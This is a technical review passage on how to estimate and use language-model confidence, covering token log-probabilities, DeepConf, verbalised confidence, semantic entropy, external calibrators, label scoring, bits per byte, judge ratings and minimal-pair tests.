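Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains arrive at 42 and the other 40% at 36, and that each chain has settled on its answer by its last line. The final token then has a probability near 1 in every run. A user who makes one request might see a probability of 0.99 for "42", even though the model's overall probability of answering 42 is about 0.6. The uncertainty is about which answer a chain will reach, and a single chain doesn't show it. *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this explanation. Averaged over many chains, token confidence spiked where the final answer first appeared and had no consistent pattern elsewhere.

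Agreement between chains is not calibrated either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned first were underconfident on school-level word problems, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these easy problems, but overconfident on competition-level ones. Their explanation is that training can adjust the probability of a meaning only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. On a hard problem, it usually can't predict this until it has done the working. The same base models were calibrated on the same mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter does not explain the miscalibration.

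Log-probabilities inside the chain may still help to pick out the better chains. The most developed version is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested on mathematics contests. At each position it takes the log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens and averages them with the sign reversed:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

A high C means that most of the candidates were very unlikely, so the probability was concentrated on one or two tokens. C is 1.41 for "noon", "six" and "dawn", and 3.08 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. One version averages C over the last 2,048 tokens of each chain, keeps the 10% of chains with the highest averages, and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 512 chains per problem.

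| Model | Contest | One chain | Majority of 512 | Top 10% by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Most of the gain over a single chain comes from voting, which needs no log-probabilities. Weighting the votes by average confidence without discarding any chains changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Discarding the least confident 90% had much larger effects, raising accuracy in some cases and lowering it in others. The HMMT set has 30 problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's loss of 4 points is about one problem and DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14 points is about four. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to chains that are confident but wrong, and call this a key limitation.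 *STaR* (2025), which concerns questions about tables, reports the same weakness and combines token confidence with agreement among chains.

DeepConf saves computation more reliably than it improves accuracy. It can also stop a chain as soon as its confidence drops below a threshold set from 16 complete chains. With the stricter threshold, this cut generated tokens by 44% to 85% and never lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

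Reasoning models' shorter chains are more often correct, and a later paper, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), finds that much of what confidence filtering detects in the chains it studied is this effect of length. If that holds more widely, anyone who can see each chain's length could get part of the benefit without log-probabilities. For now, users cannot apply confidence filtering to closed reasoning models, because it requires the log-probabilities of reasoning that OpenAI hides.

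### Hard cases

Custers and Aslansefat built a system of model agents that prepares insurance data, fits a risk model and reviews the result, with a certainty score derived from log-probabilities. They tested it on 20 deliberately corrupted datasets. Using Llama 2, the system caught 45% of the errors, and its certainty was 0.73 on both the corrupted and the clean data. Using Qwen2.5, it caught 90%, with a lower certainty of 0.58. The score barely changed in response to bad input, and the more confident model was less reliable. Custers and Aslansefat tested only small models, but the result is a good reason not to compare raw confidence between models.

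Wang and colleagues use contradictions between a model's explanations as a second signal. They have the model explain a claim first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false, and use another model to measure how much the explanations contradict each other. If the model is certain of its verdict but the explanations conflict, they treat the verdict as a likely hallucination and search for evidence. On scientific claims, the combined score for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an expected calibration error of 0.13, against 0.24 for verbalised confidence, the figure the model states when asked.

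An answer can have a low probability because the question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". There are 74 such numbers. A model that always picked one of them at random would never be wrong, yet each answer would have a probability of about 1.4% and the entropy would be high. Grouping replies by meaning doesn't help, because 4 and 6 are different answers. P(True) can handle this case because it measures the probability the model gives to a particular answer being correct. An ambiguous question has a similar effect on likelihood when a model divides its probability between two readings, each with its own right answer. P(True) then depends on which reading the model uses when it judges the answer.

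Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that a model's confidence can also shift substantially when a clear question is reworded, for example from "What is the capital of France?" to "Which city serves as France's capital?". Averaging the scores over several rewordings makes them steadier. However, most of the improvement in their full method comes from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which few API users can see.

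**Errors repeated in the training data.** One question in TruthfulQA, a test built around tempting falsehoods, describes an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins, because Presley's father was not an actor. "Presley" follows "Elvis" so often in text that a good text predictor should give it a high probability. Sampling more answers may not expose such an error, because methods based on disagreement miss the mistakes a model makes every time, as Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. P(True) may also miss the error, because it asks the same model whether its answer is true.

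Post-training can help here, even though it harms calibration elsewhere. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but improved a great deal after RLHF. Kadavath and colleagues also found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they could see the options, so popular errors do not always get too much probability. But calibration is an average over many questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in 20 of the answers to which it assigns 95% probability, and log-probability can't distinguish that answer from the other 19.

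## Estimating confidence from text alone

A user who cannot get log-probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence, sample several answers and check whether they agree, or train a second model to score the first one's answers. On free-text questions, these methods can estimate confidence better than token probabilities, though most cost several times as much per answer. When the answer is a single label, a log-probability is quicker, cheaper and more precise.

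### Asking the model

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) get a verbalised confidence score by showing a model the question and its own answer and asking for a number from 0 to 100. A user can also request the number in the same reply as the answer, which adds only a few tokens.

The confidence that models state is usually too high. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3 4B answer questions that require combining several facts and then state its confidence. It got 26% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.64, so its stated confidence must have averaged around 90%.

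Asking a model for alternative answers improves its confidence estimates. In a verbalised probability distribution, the model lists several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that must add up to 1. For the capital of Australia, it might write Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and none of the above 0.10. On the same questions, this format cut Qwen3 4B's ECE to 0.20 in a single call. Wang and Zhang suggest that listing alternatives makes the model compare them, and that "none of the above" lets it express its remaining uncertainty. Converting phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers gave the worst average results of the four formats they tried.

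Developers could correct much of the overconfidence in training. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right with probability q, and the model states confidence c. If training penalises the squared gap between c and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

which is lowest at c = q, so the accurate number is also the best one to state. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training of this kind. Users of a closed model usually have to make do with prompts, which it says do not consistently remove overconfidence unless combined with sampling.

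### Counting agreement

The simplest sampling method sends the same question several times and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. Users can also combine that share with stated confidence. Suppose five replies to the question about Australia are Canberra (0.9), Canberra (0.8), Canberra (0.9), Sydney (0.7) and Sydney (0.6):

- Agreement alone gives 3/5, or 0.60.
- *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the stated confidence of the replies that match the majority, which gives 0.87. The two replies that said Sydney have no effect on the average.
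- *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) adds up the confidence behind each answer and divides by the total, which gives 2.6/3.9, or 0.67.

In its tests, weighting replies by a single stated confidence worked worse than counting them equally. Weighting them by a verbalised probability distribution worked better and used relatively few tokens.

Agreement is also a coarse measure. With five samples it can take only five values, and on easy questions most answers tie at 5 out of 5. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) shows how much these ties can inflate the method's score. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scores each method by discarding the least confident answers and measuring the accuracy of the rest, averaged over every possible cut-off. No cut-off can separate tied answers, so the evaluator has to choose how to fill the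 gaps. Agreement ranked first with 0.814 when the gaps were filled with straight lines, but fourth with 0.703 when they were filled with steps. Sampling combined with stated confidence barely changed, from 0.795 to 0.790, and moved from third to first.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting is harder with free text, because two replies can say the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the replies first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do it as follows:

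1. They sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1.
2. They ask another model, GPT-3.5, whether one answer implies another in the context of the question. Two answers that imply each other go into the same group.
3. They compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ P(group) log P(group).

A low value means most answers share one meaning. The measure has two forms, which differ only in how they compute P(group). The probability-weighted form adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in a group and divides by the total for all groups. The count-only form uses the group's share of the samples, so it needs no log-probabilities.

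Suppose four samples produce these replies:

| Reply | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 | Sydney |
| Canberra | 0.22 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.18 | Canberra |

The probabilities add up to 0.90, so the probability-weighted form gives Sydney 0.30/0.90 = 1/3 and Canberra 2/3, for an entropy of 0.64. The count-only form gives them 1/4 and 3/4, for an entropy of 0.56. Without any grouping, the entropy over the four wordings would be 1.37, almost the maximum of 1.39, even though three of the four replies name Canberra.

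The example uses the probability of each whole reply. Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead, so that long answers don't get less weight because of their length. They say averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

Across six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of factual and mathematical questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). Counting the answers in each group worked about as well as weighting them by their log-probabilities, so almost all the improvement came from the grouping.

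Farquhar and colleagues also used the count-only form of semantic entropy to study GPT-4, which returned no log-probabilities at the time. They split GPT-4's short biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

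Semantic entropy can group answers incorrectly, however. Asked when a television company launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Like other measures of disagreement, it also misses errors that a model makes every time.

This method takes more computation than generating ten answers, because a model must also compare each new answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing group. That requires 18 comparisons if all ten answers agree and 90 if they all differ, though a small model can make them.

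### How 24 text-only methods compare

Wang and Zhang ran 24 text-only methods on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, three with free-text answers and one with multiple choice. Methods that sample repeatedly used five samples. The table shows results for some of the methods, averaged over the four models. Wang and Zhang give costs only as low, medium or high.

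| Method | Cost | AUROC, free text | ECE, free text | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | Low | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Verbalised distribution | Low | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Verbalised distribution, 5 samples | Medium | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy (count-only) | Medium | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Medium | 0.78 | 0.15 | Not tested |
| SteerConf | Medium | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
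| DiNCo | Medium | 0.82 | 0.13 | Not tested |
| T3 | Medium | Not tested | Not tested | 0.86 |

SelfCheckGPT measures how far other samples contradict an answer. SteerConf repeats the question under prompts that urge more or less caution, and lowers the score if the answer or the stated confidence changes. DiNCo also collects the model's confidence in rival answers. If a model gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.6 as Australia's capital, they can't both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total, 1.5, to get 0.6, and averages that with the agreement among samples. T3 has the model argue for every option before assigning probabilities.

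No method was best in every case, but the verbalised distribution seems to give the best results for the compute it uses. With a single call it did about as well as semantic entropy did with five samples, and with five samples it had the best average calibration. More elaborate methods weren't reliably better. One that had several model agents debate each question was in the high-compute group and reached only 0.79 on free text.

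Sampling can also make calibration worse. On questions about a passage of text, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time and a single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.01. With five samples the ECE rose to 0.11, probably because an occasional stray answer lowered confidence in answers that were nearly always right.

The ECE figures for SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy deserve less weight than the AUROCs, because neither method produces a probability directly and Wang and Zhang had to convert the scores into probabilities. They also tested no method based on log-probabilities, so their results rank the text-only methods against each other but not against methods that use log-probabilities.

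### External calibrators

An external calibrator is a separate model that reads a question and an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. To build Pinocchio, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, chosen to be hard enough that strong models still make many mistakes. Pinocchio reads the question, the answer and, where available, the names of the benchmark and the answering model. It writes one token for "correct" or "incorrect", and the probability of "correct" is the score.

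Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862 on new questions answered by the same seven models. It averaged 0.814 on thirteen unseen models, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained and returns no log-probabilities. Performance on unseen models depended heavily on including weaker models in the training data. A version trained on only the four strongest averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models.

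Hayes and colleagues used 1,953 answers for their main comparison, on which Pinocchio scored 0.863. Verbalised confidence scored 0.610, or 0.649 when combined with the length of the answer. GPT-5-mini, with no special training, scored 0.532 when asked to judge the answers. Sampling from a small open-weight model instead of the model that wrote the answer scored below 0.5.

This comparison makes Pinocchio look better than it is. It pools benchmarks of very different difficulty, with accuracy ranging from 17% to 88%, and Pinocchio's input includes the benchmark's name. Based on the accuracies that Hayes and colleagues list, a score that ignored the content of each answer and used only its benchmark's average accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.75, higher than any of their baselines.

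Pinocchio still learns something from the answers themselves. Without the names of the benchmark and the model, its AUROC was 0.813. Hayes and colleagues also tested it on 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. It ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" made little difference, so it isn't just detecting hedging.

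Performance varied widely between benchmarks, from 0.958 on LiveBench, a mixed set of reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, to 0.557 on expert-level questions with images. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 0.653. Many of the wrong answers that Pinocchio scored highly were plausible descriptions of images. It also gave low scores to some right answers that were very short or oddly formatted. When Hayes and colleagues used it on individual steps of reasoning, it did little better than chance, at 0.53.

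Its probabilities also need adjusting for each new model. On four unseen open-weight models, the ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30. Refitting the scores on 100 graded answers reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.08. A user therefore needs at least a small set of questions with known answers.

Even with an AUROC of 0.86, most answers to hard questions would need checking. A company using Pinocchio could release between 14% and 21% of these answers without checking them, depending on the model, if it wanted no more than 5% of those released to be wrong.

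### Log-probabilities and text-only methods on the same questions

Few studies test both kinds of method on the same models and questions. The table combines two that do. The results for the first four methods come from Farquhar and colleagues, who tested six chat models. The rest come from Hayes and colleagues, who had Llama 3.1 8B answer 700 hard questions. Extra calls are those beyond the one that produced the answer.

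| Method | Uses log-probabilities | AUROC | Extra calls | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Six chat models, sentence-length answers* | | | | |
| Entropy without grouping | Yes | 0.691 | 10 | Not reported |
| P(True) | Yes | 0.698 | 11 | Not reported |
| Semantic entropy, weighted | Yes | 0.790 | 10, plus grouping | Not reported |
| Semantic entropy, count-only | No | Similar | 10, plus grouping | Not reported |
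| *Llama 3.1 8B, hard questions* | | | | |
| Average log-probability | Yes | 0.413 | 0 | None |
| Lowest token log-probability | Yes | 0.447 | 0 | None |
| Sum of log-probabilities | Yes | 0.521 | 0 | None |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.476 | 10, plus grouping | Not reported |
| Best sampling method | No | 0.574 | 10 | Not reported |
| Pinocchio | No | 0.811 | 0, plus one pass of Pinocchio | About 0.1 s |

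For sentence-length answers, the count-only method clearly beat entropy without grouping and P(True), both of which use log-probabilities. But all of these methods draw ten samples, so the comparison doesn't cover scoring a single answer, the use of log-probabilities that takes the least compute. P(True) improved with model size, and all six models date from 2023, so the gap may be smaller today.

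Hayes and colleagues scored single answers and concluded that log-probabilities carry "no usable correctness signal" on hard questions. Their test does not support so broad a conclusion, because they measured the likelihood of the whole response, which reflects both uncertainty about the facts and the choice of wording. They did not test P(True) or the probability of the final answer alone.

Mixing benchmarks is an even bigger problem here than in the main comparison. Llama's accuracy ranged from 2% on one benchmark to 53% on another, so a score based only on each benchmark's accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. When AUROC is calculated for each of the seven benchmarks and then averaged, Pinocchio's is about 0.75 and the best sampling method's is about 0.63. Pinocchio still does better, but by much less than in the table. Hayes and colleagues don't report the log-probability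 scores by benchmark. They also list 0.610 for verbalised confidence on this test, but the same figure appears in their main comparison, which used other models, so it may not be a result for Llama.

Semantic entropy did no better than chance on these questions, and raising the number of samples from 10 to 40 didn't help. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, the same software scored 0.740. Hayes and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. On hard problems, the model often takes the same wrong approach in every sample. Also, the small model that groups the answers was trained on pairs of short sentences and performs poorly on answers several paragraphs long.

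Log-probabilities have a clear advantage when the answer is a single label and the model doesn't reason first. In that case, agreement among ten samples only roughly estimates a probability that the API could return with the first answer. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, counting agreement cost 4 times as much as asking for the label alone, and sampling stated confidences cost 5 to 7 times as much.

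Generating extra text also takes time. Xin and colleagues needed about 20 milliseconds to read an 8-billion-parameter model's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question. Generating two rewordings of the question first raised this to about 1,600 milliseconds. Six rewordings took barely longer than two when the processor handled one question at a time. With 16 questions at once, the time per question was about 10 milliseconds without rewordings, 188 with two and 357 with six. Parallel sampling can therefore avoid much of the delay from additional rewordings on an idle machine, but less of it on a busy one.

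Pinocchio itself relies on a token probability. When Hayes and colleagues had it write out a number instead, its AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.749. They had trained it to answer with a single token, so the comparison favored the token probability.

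## Scoring labels, benchmarks and sentences by likelihood

Researchers can also score a text they supply by adding up the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. This lets them compare any texts, including ones the model would almost never write.

The supplied text may be a single word at the end of a prompt, such as a label, or a whole document. A single word often appears in the list of top-k log-probabilities, but longer texts usually require prompt scoring, which OpenAI does not offer for its chat models.

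### Classifying by label probability

Suppose an email provider asks a model, "Is this email spam? Answer Yes or No." The next token is "Yes" with probability 0.36, "No" with 0.54 and something else with 0.10. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for the two labels gives a spam score of 0.36/0.90 = 0.40.

Someone who sees only the text will most likely read "No". With the score, the provider can choose a threshold to suit the decision. If deleting a genuine email is nine times as bad as letting spam through, deletion is worthwhile only when p > 9(1 − p), or p > 0.9, where p is the probability that the email is spam. If moving a genuine email to the junk folder is only half as bad as letting spam through, the threshold for moving it falls to 1/3, and this email goes to the junk folder.

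These thresholds are right only if the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, the provider can try different thresholds on emails it has already labelled and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This only requires the scores to rank emails well.

Dividing by the total also assumes that the model would answer with one of the labels, as Katz (2026) notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. Label probabilities of 0.004 and 0.006 would give the same score of 0.40, even though the model would almost certainly write something else, so the total is worth checking first.

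**Labels with several tokens.** In the forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer's script for sorting documents into ten types had to use "white" for "whitepaper" and "th" for "thesis", because those labels take more than one token. The probability of "whitepaper" is the probability of "white" times the probability of "paper" after "white". A top-k list for the first position gives only the first factor, which can be far higher than the probability of the whole label. It also can't separate "not spam" from "not sure", because both start with "not". The simplest solution is to use one-token labels, such as letters. Prompt scoring can handle longer labels, because it gives the probability of each token.

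**Synonyms.** Suppose the next token is "spam" with probability 0.25, "Spam" with 0.15, "junk" with 0.12 and "legitimate" with 0.40. Comparing only "spam" with "legitimate" gives spam a score of 0.25/0.65 = 0.38. Counting all three words for spam raises the score to 0.52/0.92 = 0.57, which changes the label to spam. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for checking statements about images that adds up the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and versions with a leading space. Reading the probabilities was also faster than generating an answer and avoided text that the software couldn't interpret. But the researcher has to think of the synonyms in advance.

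**Labels outside the top k.** If "Yes" has probability 0.97 and "No" is missing from a list whose last entry has 0.0002, the spam score is at least 0.9998. That is precise enough for deciding to delete the email, but not for ranking it against other obvious spam. The problem grows with the number of labels. When the developer in the forum thread told a model to pick any of the ten document types at random, "article" and "blog" took 99.7% of the probability, and the other eight shared 0.3%. Short lists of options usually cause no trouble. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, found the answer letters consistently among GPT-4o's top 20 tokens.

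An API that returned only the generated token's log-probability would be less useful here. It would show that "No" had probability 0.54, and therefore that "Yes" had at most 0.46, but not the exact probability of "Yes".

### Multiple-choice benchmarks

There are three common ways to find out which option a model chooses:

| Method | What the model sees | Its answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
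| Cloze scoring | The question and one option at a time | The option with the highest log-probability | Prompt scoring |
| Lettered scoring | The question and all the options | The most probable letter | Top-k |
| Generation | The question and all the options | Whatever it writes | Text only |

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options can't matter in cloze scoring, because the model never sees them together. Their length and wording do matter. Suppose the question is why the sky is blue. "Ocean reflection" has two tokens and a total log-probability of −5, while "Air scatters blue light more strongly" has six tokens and a total of −9. The wrong answer has the higher total, but the right one has the higher average per token (−1.5 against −2.5). Another correction subtracts the log-probability that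 the option has without the question, so that common phrases don't score higher just because they are common.

Wording still affects scores after averaging. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that two phrasings of the same answer can get different scores, and that rarer words lower the score.

Lettered scoring avoids this, but the most probable letter may not be the answer the model would give. For example, if a model starts its reply with "My" 95% of the time, "A" 3% and "C" 1%, lettered scoring records A, but the full reply may be "My answer is C". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, for models trained to follow instructions, scores based on the first token "heavily" misrepresented the text answers. The scores were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt and more biased towards particular options than the text answers were. The mismatch matters most for sensitive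 questions, which a model may refuse to answer.

*Look at the Text* (2024) altered the questions and found that text answers were more robust to the changes than first-token answers. The two were about equally robust only for Mistral, the one model whose first-token answers matched its text answers. Generation is therefore the better test for a chat model that people will use through its text. Likelihood scoring remains useful for base models, which often don't follow instructions, and it takes less computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one step per option for scoring a multiple-choice question by likelihood, and one step per token for generating an answer.

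Models are harder to compare when they are scored by different methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open-weight models on university-level mathematics by the likelihood of each answer option. It has closed models generate an answer instead, because their probabilities are unavailable. Part of any gap in scores between an open-weight and a closed model could therefore come from the method.

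### More precise results from the same questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Scoring each question by the probability of the right answer, instead of by one sampled answer, cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error falls from 1.6 to 0.9 percentage points, the same precision as 3,000 questions answered once each. Without log-probabilities, evaluators can average several sampled answers per question, which cuts the variance by a third with two answers, by half with four and by five-ninths with six.

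Using probabilities helps more when two models answer the same questions. If the models' chances of answering each question correctly have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores on 1,000 questions is 4.0 points with one sampled answer per question and 1.8 points with probabilities. A gap of 3 points would be statistically significant only with probabilities.

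Setting the temperature to 0 also makes the answers repeatable, but in this example the total variance is the same as for one sampled answer, because the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong.

This use requires the probability of the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. So the generated token's log-probability is not enough, but a list of log-probabilities for the k most likely tokens usually is. The method works only when the model answers without reasoning first.

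### Bits per byte

Developers also test models on how well they predict ordinary text, with no questions at all. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token, is a poor way to compare models that divide text into different tokens. Bits per byte solves this by dividing by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token) / number of bytes

A byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark in plain English text. APIs usually return natural logarithms, which convert to base 2 when divided by 0.693. Here are two invented models scored on the same passage of 1,000 bytes:

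| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Average bits per token | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Perplexity | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Total bits | 600 | 560 |
| Bits per byte | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Model A has the lower perplexity only because it divides the text into more pieces, each easier to predict. Model B gives the whole passage a higher probability. The total also determines how far the passage can be compressed. An ideal compression program using Model B's probabilities could store it in about 560 bits instead of 8,000.

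The calculation needs the log-probability of every token in a text the evaluator chooses, so it requires prompt scoring. The text should also be new to the model, because a passage from its training data would make the model look better than it is.

### Ratings from model judges

Researchers often have one model rate another's answers, for example from 1 to 5. A judge with access to log-probabilities can replace the printed rating with the average of all the ratings, weighted by probability:

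| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.4 |

The printed ratings are tied, but the judge's probabilities favour Answer B.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. The weighted rating agreed with people more often than the most likely rating did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges rated each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without reasoning first, the weighted rating raised agreement on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

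Almost all of this gain comes from breaking ties, which count as half right. GPT-4o's most likely ratings were tied for 17% of pairs, and the weighted ratings were higher for the better answer in 72% of those. Breaking these ties accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained, and for Llama, 6.7 of 7.1. A finer scale did not remove the need for probabilities, since GPT-4o's ratings still tied on 20% of pairs when it could give any score from 1 to 99.

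Having a strong judge model compare two answers side by side is a good alternative for users who get only text. When GPT-4o compared each pair in both orders, its choices matched people's 89.7% of the time without probabilities, and adding probabilities raised this only to 90.5%. But comparing every pair among many answers takes far more requests than rating each one, and Llama did worse at comparing answers directly than at rating them separately.

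The weighted average is less useful when the judge reasons before giving a rating. Reasoning first reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's ratings by more than half, which left little information beyond the most likely rating. With the weighted average, judges did better without reasoning first in 30 of 40 comparisons.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *JudgeMoE*, which tested small open-weight judges with five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. Weighted ratings matched human scores better than the most likely rating in most of the valid tests, but no scale was consistently best. They also trained a system to combine the full distributions of six judges, with weights that varied by answer. Across ten test settings, its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.38, which is fairly low but higher than the 0.30 for equal weights and the 0.34 for the best single judge in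 each setting. The gain over the best single judge could have been due to chance, although it persisted when they added six more settings.

A top-20 list has room for every rating on a scale of 1 to 9, but not for every rating from 1 to 100.

### Surprisal and minimal pairs

Linguists use surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word in its context. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. Some studies have found that people read high-surprisal words more slowly, though Katz notes that researchers still debate the connection.

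Researchers can also use surprisal to test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a standard English test, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 kinds of grammatical rule, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).

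The sentences have to come in pairs because probability also depends on what a sentence means. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) notes that "The moons emerge" could be less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people on Earth seldom mention several moons. Comparing "The moon emerges" with "The moon emerge" keeps the meaning the same.

Minimal pairs generally require prompt scoring. If the sentences differ only in their last word, a top-k list may be enough.

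### Measuring a sentence or asking about it

A researcher without prompt scoring can ask the model which sentence is better. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether asking gives the same result as measuring probabilities directly. They tried three ways of asking on each of four tasks: predicting a sentence's last word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging single sentences and comparing two sentences. The models were three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

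Measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked better than asking the model questions, with a few exceptions on the word tasks. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less its results matched the direct measurements. Hu and Levy's explanation is that a question tests both whether a model has learned a rule and whether it can report on it, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

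This affected a dispute about whether language models know grammar. Dentella and colleagues asked models to judge sentences and reported poor results. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues retested the same sentences as minimal pairs in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), models got nearly everything right except on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, where people also do little better than chance.

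Larger models have since become better at answering such questions, but their answers are still not a substitute for their probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open-weight models and found no evidence that a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model.

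Asking a model can even be more accurate than measuring probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on how emphasis changes a sentence's meaning. If Mary gave her teacher only a book but also gave a book to a friend, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Measuring probabilities worked better for small models, but asking worked much better for the larger Gemma 4 models. Gemma 4 31B had the best result, 95.3%, when asked to choose between two sentences.

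Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison is noisy. He tested this by marking emphasis with random symbols, which models would write even less often. As he predicted, accuracy fell less when he asked the models questions than when he measured probabilities. He suggests that probabilities test something like language production and questions test something like comprehension, so researchers need both.

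*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports higher accuracy from asking the model, in a test of inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all". This is weaker evidence because the study counts every "true" response as correct, so a model that always agreed would score 100%.

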